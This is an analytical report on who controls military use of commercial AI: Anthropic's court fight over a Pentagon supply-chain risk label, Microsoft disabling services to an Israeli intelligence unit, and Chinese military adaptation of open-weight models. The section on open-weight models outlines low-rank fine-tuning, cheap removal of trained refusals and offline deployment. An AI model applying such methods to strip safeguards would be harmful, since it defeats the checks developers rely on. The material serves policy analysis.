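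An operation in Venezuela made the talks more difficult. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about such a use. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software, according to the record quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei confirmed to it that the company did not object to the use.

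Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a risk with claiming that it is essential to the military.

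Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. A day later the United States attacked Iran while Claude was still part of Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and it reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

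Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of his two designations, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. By then, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's broadest threat. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that the designation Lin was considering would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work. They said contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for national security systems, unless the department told them otherwise.

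The other designation remained in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, denied it a hearing beforehand and gone beyond the statute. She rejected only some claims against particular agencies and the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one.

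### Why two statutes gave opposite results

Hegseth had used two laws at once. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, no court had interpreted either law before this dispute, and no American company was known to have received such a designation. Anthropic also had to go to different courts under the two laws, according to Jones Walker, a law firm.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
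|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | The military's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
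| Notice to the company | None in the statute | Required, but an agency can delay it in an emergency |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The appeals court upheld the exclusion |

Anthropic had a much easier case under the older law because that law used the word "adversary". The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that had offered to help its customer leave does not easily fit that description.

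The 2018 law covers "any person", and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read its verbs broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading the company manipulates the product to deny a function. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends on what a company does, regardless of its motives.

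Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not change the majority's mind. The judges reasoned that each new version brings new training, and that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This argument is better than the largely abandoned claim about a backdoor, but the risk it describes is less alarming, because the Pentagon can keep the old version while it tests the new one.

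The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. But the wording of the statutes doesn't explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution.

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a major reason for the government's actions. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because it supported more regulation of AI. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's threat to contractors, which were not before the D.C. Circuit. The two courts gave the government different amounts of deference on national security. Lin found that the lack of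 advance notice had harmed Anthropic, while the appeals court thought that a later chance to respond had made any error harmless.

Lin's account of the motive fits the record better. The two bans had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and it was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic the day after designating it. Her ruling also records the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. However, the majority read the 2018 law as requiring the Pentagon to show only a risk that Claude would decline a task it was told to do, not that Anthropic would sabotage anything. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

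### The dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She inferred this from the other verbs in the definition and from the law's history. Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and argued for them openly. She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms that the government dislikes.

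The text offers some support to both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the others. But "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage", and readers normally take a catch-all phrase to cover things similar to those before it. "Any person" broadens who might pose a risk, but not necessarily what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own explanations of the threat supported the opposite reading.

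Henderson also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction becomes "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product if the department finds the restriction unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that honest licensing terms could now count as a security threat.

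This worry is well founded. The live filters that OpenAI controls are closer to manipulating a product to deny a function than Anthropic's contract terms were. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so it has no reason to object now, but the ruling would allow a future secretary to do so.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are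 a small sample. For now the exclusion stands, and the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems.

### The terms that rivals accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The full contracts are not public. OpenAI has published parts of its own, while Google's and xAI's terms are known mostly from press reports.

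| Supplier | What the Pentagon may do | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | Military and intelligence work within its usage policy | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No directing of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no automation of other high-stakes decisions that need human approval |
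| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; no veto over lawful operations |
| xAI | All lawful uses, as Axios reported in February | None made public |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve every target. If the directive allows a particular autonomous weapon, OpenAI's clause seems to allow it too. Anthropic's ban would have applied whatever the directive permitted.

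The directive may also change. In May Michael told a Senate subcommittee that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to a Military Times report that Fudan cites. OpenAI maintains that a later change would not loosen the limit, because its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. If a court agreed, the contract would add to the law, because the Pentagon can't rewrite a contract on its own as it can its directive.

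OpenAI went further on surveillance after critics attacked the first version of the deal. It added a term that covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which US agencies have often done without a warrant. The term probably forbids some tracking that the law allows. But it covers only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's concerns was that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

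Even a clause that only repeats the law can have some effect. A company usually cannot sue the government for illegally surveilling other people, but it may be able to complain about a breach of its own contract, or stop supplying the government. These options matter less if the company can't see what the government does. Google's terms look weaker still, because they use "should not", which is softer than "may not", and because the company reportedly has no say when the government decides that an operation is lawful.

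The Pentagon says publicly that it doesn't want either of the uses Anthropic banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's bans would have restricted the department very little. But the two sides might have disagreed about what the bans covered. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, and the Pentagon could regard analysis of data that an agency bought lawfully as ordinary intelligence work while Anthropic regarded it as mass surveillance.

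### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Katsas wrote that balancing the competing risks is the job of the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Few people who like Anthropic's two limits would want every supplier to have the power to set its own. Another company might forbid the military to use its model to defend an ally the company disapproved of.

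The government also needs to know that its tools will work. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court's majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making an operation fail. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but does not accept that it may keep control after taking the business.

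Vague terms make this worse. Some missile-defence systems already fire without a person approving each shot. A commander who wanted to connect Claude to one would have to decide, perhaps quickly, whether that counted as "lethal autonomous warfare". The parties could solve much of the problem by listing permitted systems in advance and agreeing that the supplier has no role during an operation, which Anthropic says it offered.

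Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. A manufacturer that tells an air force not to fly a jet above a certain speed is relying on its own tests of when the wings may fail, not seizing control of the air force. Amodei made this kind of argument about autonomous warfare, and it would allow the ban to end when the models improve. The Pentagon could answer that it runs its own tests and should be free to take the risk, as a pilot may in an emergency. That answer would be more convincing if the Pentagon didn't treat testing as an obstacle in its AI strategy.

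The surveillance ban is different because Anthropic objected mainly to the law. The company's claim that AI lets a government learn far more from lawfully gathered data is plausible. But if the law is out of date, legislation is a much better remedy than a software contract, and members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject. Until one passes, the limit depends on which supplier the Pentagon chooses.

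Both sides argued about who decides on military operations, but that doesn't settle whether a company may refuse to sell. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions". A company can accept that and still refuse to take part in one kind of decision, just as a printing firm can turn down a government leaflet without claiming to govern. Unless the government uses the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to do but didn't, it normally has to persuade a supplier or find another.

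The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of declining to buy Claude and requiring its contractors to use something else for jobs that needed unrestricted use. The majority accepted Hegseth's "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. That is a better reason to stop using Claude than to apply a security label that, according to Anthropic, could cost it billions of dollars. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the designation. This doesn't mean they agreed with the company's limits, but it does suggest that people who have run armed forces saw a difference between no longer using a product and labeling its maker a security risk.

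### What a contract limit can do

Even if the Pentagon had kept both of Anthropic's bans, they would have covered only a small part of military AI. Anthropic did not object to its model helping with intelligence, planning or target work as long as people made the decisions. If the official accounts of the Minab strike are right and a person approved the target, neither ban would have applied to the strike.

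Within that narrow area, the limit would have worked mainly through people on the government's side. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, but the contractors that ran Claude for the department had also agreed to the usage policy, so a firm such as Palantir had its own legal reason to refuse to build a banned application. A military lawyer could also have pointed to the clause when an office proposed such an application. These checks are useful when someone is designing a system and has time to read the contract, but they are much less likely to stop an officer from typing a forbidden request.

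Anthropic's remedies after a breach would have been limited too. A lawsuit over a classified operation would be slow, and a judge might decline to hear it. Withholding the next model would hurt the military only if rival models were clearly worse.

The number of rivals probably weakens any single company's limits more than anything else does. With several models on the same classified network, an officer whose request breaks one supplier's terms can give the job to another supplier's model. Fudan University observes that buying from several suppliers reduces each one's power to enforce its own policy, although the Pentagon presents the approach as a way to avoid depending on one company. A limit would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on it, but the companies compete for the same contracts, and an agreement among them to refuse certain work could raise antitrust problems.

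## Can a supplier police a foreign military? Microsoft, OpenAI models and Israel

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off part of a service that an Israeli intelligence unit still had under contract, something Anthropic could not do to the Pentagon. The Guardian called it the first known cutoff of its kind, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft could do this because the service ran on its own servers. Four months earlier, it had reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military and found nothing wrong. It looked again after journalists published details of what the unit was storing.

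### What the Israeli military bought

Israel's defence ministry bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The purchases became public in January 2025 with +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian. It drew on leaked commercial records from the ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

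The Israeli army began buying GPT-4, OpenAI's latest language model at the time, in August 2023. OpenAI's usage policy banned military use until January 2024. OpenAI says it has no partnership with the Israeli military, and Microsoft says Israel's defense ministry is bound by Microsoft's terms. A developer's ban may therefore have little effect once another company resells the model.

Translation made up about half of the ministry's use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war in Gaza, and GPT-4 made up about a quarter. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work, but the records don't show whether GPT-4 ran on any of those systems.

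The Associated Press followed in February with its own investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). According to internal company data, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes).

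+972 Magazine had reported a 64-fold increase in AI use by March 2024. The two investigations may have used different baselines or counted different services. Usage must have started low for either multiple to be possible, and neither figure gives the number of requests the army made.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. The officer could then search the text for things like people giving each other directions, and check the results against the army's own targeting systems to locate the people. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by machine mistranslations from Arabic into Hebrew, though the article does not link those mistakes to a Microsoft or OpenAI product. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that AI helps it find more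 targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy".

This is good evidence that commercial models helped prepare intelligence for targeting. There is no public evidence that GPT-4 itself proposed a target.

### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review in May. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents, and found "no evidence to date" that its technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged selling the military advanced AI and cloud services (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

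The finding of "no evidence" covered only what Microsoft could examine, which left large gaps. Microsoft said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, and it also could not see the ministry's work with other cloud companies.

On 6 August the Guardian and its partners published a much more specific story about Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. A separate, customised area of Azure let it store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and it aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

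The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, in the Netherlands. It was unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military went further, stating that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft later found evidence of the ministry's data storage in the Netherlands, which casts doubt on the military's denial.

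On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Neither review looked at the customer's files. The main difference seems to be that in the second, the investigators knew which unit, data centre and kind of data to look for.

### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services that came with them. The subscriptions served "a unit" that Smith did not name but that press reports identified as Unit 8200. He did not name the AI services either, so it isn't public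 whether they included OpenAI's models.

Microsoft based its decision on a rule in its standard terms against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company applied this rule in every country, so it is broader than the ban Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon, which protected only Americans.

Smith did not address whether the calls had helped to plan airstrikes. In May, Microsoft had said its terms also prohibited use "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all combat use. Microsoft presumably reads it as covering only unlawful harm, which would require the company to judge individual strikes. A ban on mass surveillance is easier for a cloud company to apply because it depends on how much data the customer collects and about whom.

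Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. An intelligence unit other than the one Microsoft cut off could presumably still use these services to translate intercepted messages.

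### Where the data went

Unit 8200 had reportedly moved much of the data by the time Microsoft acted. Ynet cited sources who said the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes in the Dutch data centre and moved it in a hurry after the August story, possibly to Amazon Web Services. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. Microsoft's summary only repeats public reporting that the ministry apparently planned to use "a competing cloud platform".

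The seven weeks between the story and the cutoff gave the unit time to leave. If Microsoft had acted faster, it would have been punishing a customer based only on a newspaper article. The delay also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, which seems fair. Unfortunately, any procedure that is fair to the customer also gives it notice and time to copy its data.

Covington's final findings matched those from September. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which relays reporting by the Israeli business daily Globes. The June summary does not mention his departure.

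Israel's defence ministry has reduced its dependence on Microsoft. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel offices defense ties*, the ministry has already moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google, and is expected to seek to renew key Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale in late 2026.

Campaigners think Microsoft has not gone far enough. In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), a group of human rights organisations asked the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In August 2026, protest organisers were still asking it to cut all military ties, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

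### How a supplier learns of a breach

Without opening a customer's files, a cloud company knows how much storage the customer rents and where, which AI tools it pays for, and what the company's salespeople and engineers have written to it. Microsoft's investigators worked from records of this kind. They could establish that an intelligence customer kept a huge amount of data in the Netherlands and used AI services. But the rule on mass surveillance depends on whether the recordings are of a few thousand suspects or a whole population, and invoices can't show that.

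Only the content could settle that, and Microsoft promises customers not to look at it. The promise is reasonable, since no hospital or bank would want its cloud company reading its files, and an intelligence agency would want it even less. But it also stops Microsoft from checking whether customers are breaking its rule against mass surveillance. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

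Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters. The ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from the company between October 2023 and June 2024, and one officer said Microsoft's developers were so embedded that they seemed like part of the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that customers weren't supposed to tell Microsoft's local executives exactly what the project was for, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Staff who hold Israeli security clearances may not be free to report such a suspicion to headquarters. Microsoft is now reviewing how it oversees clearances in certain countries, which suggests that it also sees a problem.

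Leaks finally brought the information to Microsoft's leadership. Employees had also protested, one of them by interrupting chief executive Satya Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference, and 60 investors had asked for a review of how Microsoft handles customers who misuse its AI. Microsoft has since added an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse, and it is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. These steps should help, because an engineer can now raise a concern without calling a reporter, but they won't help much if the only people who know about the misuse are in the customer's own unit.

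Relying on journalists also makes enforcement depend on which militaries the press covers. Reporters had been investigating the Israeli military's use of AI for well over a year and had sources inside Unit 8200. An army in a less closely watched war could misuse the same service for years without anyone leaking it.

European regulators might learn more than Microsoft did, because some of the data was in the EU. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland's data protection authority to investigate the stored calls, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app that Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski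 nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Microsoft said it would respond to regulators and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what customers run.

### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon would reportedly have found it much harder to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to Israel's ministries and security bodies. Microsoft bid for the contract but lost, and continued to sell to the defence ministry on its standard commercial terms.

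The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished another investigation by the Guardian and its partners, describes two unusual demands that Israel made of Google and Amazon. Both appear in leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, which include a final version of the contract. The first bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. The second requires them to secretly alert Israel if a foreign authority orders them to hand over Israel's data.

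| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Type of contract | Standard commercial terms | Special agreement with the Israeli government |
| If the use breaches the supplier's terms | Microsoft can disable the service, and did | The companies reportedly may not restrict it |
| Location of the data | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | Data centres in Israel, built for the programme |
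| If a foreign authority demands data | No special term reported | The companies must reportedly alert Israel in secret |

Google describes the contract differently. Its spokesperson said that Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service", and that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. Both accounts of the terms could be accurate, but a customer's promise to follow the rules is worth very little if the contract also forbids the supplier to act when the customer breaks them.

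If the leaked terms are genuine, Microsoft's cutoff pushed business towards suppliers that have less power to object. It still had some effect, because moving thousands of terabytes is expensive and disruptive, the publicity was damaging, and other customers now know that Microsoft will sometimes enforce its terms. But the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded are probably no better off if the recordings are now on another company's servers. A limit on a foreign military works only if most of the large suppliers adopt it, and here two of the three had reportedly agreed in advance to give up the right to impose one.

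### The view from states that buy

The Israeli case looks like a warning about suppliers for governments that can't build their own cloud or frontier model. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* presents the cutoff and the internal investigation that followed as among the drawbacks of Israel's reliance on global software companies.

Their worry is legitimate, because an army may have retrained its analysts around a translation tool and dismissed its human translators. If the supplier withdraws the tool in the middle of a war, the army will probably keep fighting with worse information, and civilians could suffer for it. That decision would rest with foreign executives whom the army's own citizens never elected. The law may also force a supplier to withdraw. As early as 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to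 orders "to prevent or restrict services", and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

Israel had the money and the market to demand the Nimbus terms. Most importing states don't, and will have to accept the standard contract. They could reasonably ask for more predictability, such as a list of prohibited uses specific enough for a military lawyer to apply, and a notice period before the supplier withdraws anything that protects people, such as air-raid warnings. Microsoft says its reforms are partly meant to make its decisions more predictable for customers. But a supplier that agreed to give notice in every case would give a future customer in Unit 8200's position time to move its files.

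Such dependence can be worth keeping, because the possibility of losing a service is one of the few outside constraints on how an army uses commercial AI, particularly when its own courts and legislature ask few questions. A government can escape that constraint by keeping a second supplier, as Israel did, or by negotiating away the supplier's right to leave. It can also run a model on its own servers from weights it already holds, which leaves no service to cut off.

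## Can licences keep open-weight models from foreign militaries?

A licence can keep an open-weight model from militaries that are willing to obey it, but it does very little to stop others, because a developer can't control who has a model's weights after publishing them. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have both released models under licences that forbid military use, and military researchers in China have worked with both companies' models.

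### How an army adapts a downloaded model

An army that wants an assistant to answer questions about enemy equipment can have an engineer download an open model's weights from a public site such as Hugging Face. The model's developer learns at most that someone downloaded the file, under whatever name the engineer gave. If the engineer downloads a copy that another user uploaded, the developer doesn't learn even that.

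The engineer then fine-tunes the model on the army's own data. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Chinese researchers often use low-rank adaptation, a method that needs relatively little computing power. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. The engineer leaves a table W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold only 80,000 numbers together, about a third of one per cent as many. The army does all of this on its own computers, so the developer has no chance to object.

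Fine-tuning can also remove the model's trained refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of doing this to a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Next, the engineer connects the model to tools, as with any agent, and to the army's documents. Ordinary software searches the documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. The weights don't change, and no data goes back to the developer.

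Finally, the engineer shrinks the model and moves it to a network with no outside connection, where the developer has no account to close or service to switch off. A model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At four bits, it takes up 6.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, usually with some loss of quality.

Meta tells customers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what they type into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out. Anthropic at least knows who its classified customers are and can withhold its next model from them, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know that an army is using it and offers its next model to everyone.

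### ChatBIT and Meta's exception for American forces

The best-known case, now mainly of historical interest, is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and answers that six Chinese researchers described in a 2024 paper. The researchers worked at three institutions, two of them under the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November.

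The researchers started from a version of Llama with 13 billion weights and added 100,000 records of military dialogue. It isn't certain which version they used, because Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama.

ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, and reported that ChatBIT did better. The Jamestown Foundation recounts one example in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. The test used BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that measure how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue would probably do well on such a test without being much use to a commander. The result sounded more impressive than it was because Vicuna supposedly had about 90% of GPT-4's ability.

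Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of text fragments that large models learn from. The comparison is slightly unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. But Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. The researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service, but they hoped to extend it later to planning, simulation and command decisions.

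Other Chinese papers from that period were more ambitious. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 set the strategy for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the rapid adjustments. In simulation, this combination raised the reward score by roughly 25 to 31%. That is weak evidence that it would work against a real radar, but it suggests the researchers wanted to use the model as more than a chatbot.

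Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but it doesn't appear to have sued anyone.

The same month, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Scale AI wanted its military version of Llama to help identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available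 To US Military, Government Allies* reported that Meta later added allies in Europe and Asia.

Meta kept the ban on military use, in almost the same words, in its policy for Llama 4. Government agencies can ask for permission for a prohibited use case by case. Meta therefore decides which armies are allowed to use Llama, though others could use it without permission.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military documents

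Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, in just one. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek (*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, 2025). Private firms won most of the contracts.

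The requested tasks vary widely. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit that wanted DeepSeek for translating, extracting information and analysing flight paths. Another wanted it in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a training ground for hacking, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

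The record for 2026 includes more developers. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the military issued a notice in January seeking servers for a command system that would support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A project in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network without internet access. In July the military wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

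These notices are good evidence of what Chinese units want but much weaker evidence of what they have. A buyer can cancel a tender, and a contractor can deliver something that doesn't work. A few dozen notices are also a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 that the PLA's procurement platform posts each day. BusinessWorld reports that Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown's researchers had seen. McFaul and Bresnick write at one point that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, which requests for proposals can't establish, although they concede that the documents don't support comprehensive claims. The House investigators identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

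Some evidence comes closer to showing deployment. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) cites a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources, though the contractor has an obvious interest in making that claim. In March 2026 another supplier, DataExa, launched MilClaw, a military version of the OpenClaw agent, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. DataExa's customers include the PLA's ground forces, but the launch doesn't show that they use MilClaw.

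Research papers mostly describe experiments. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, a PLA intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and trained a domestic model to run entirely inside military networks.

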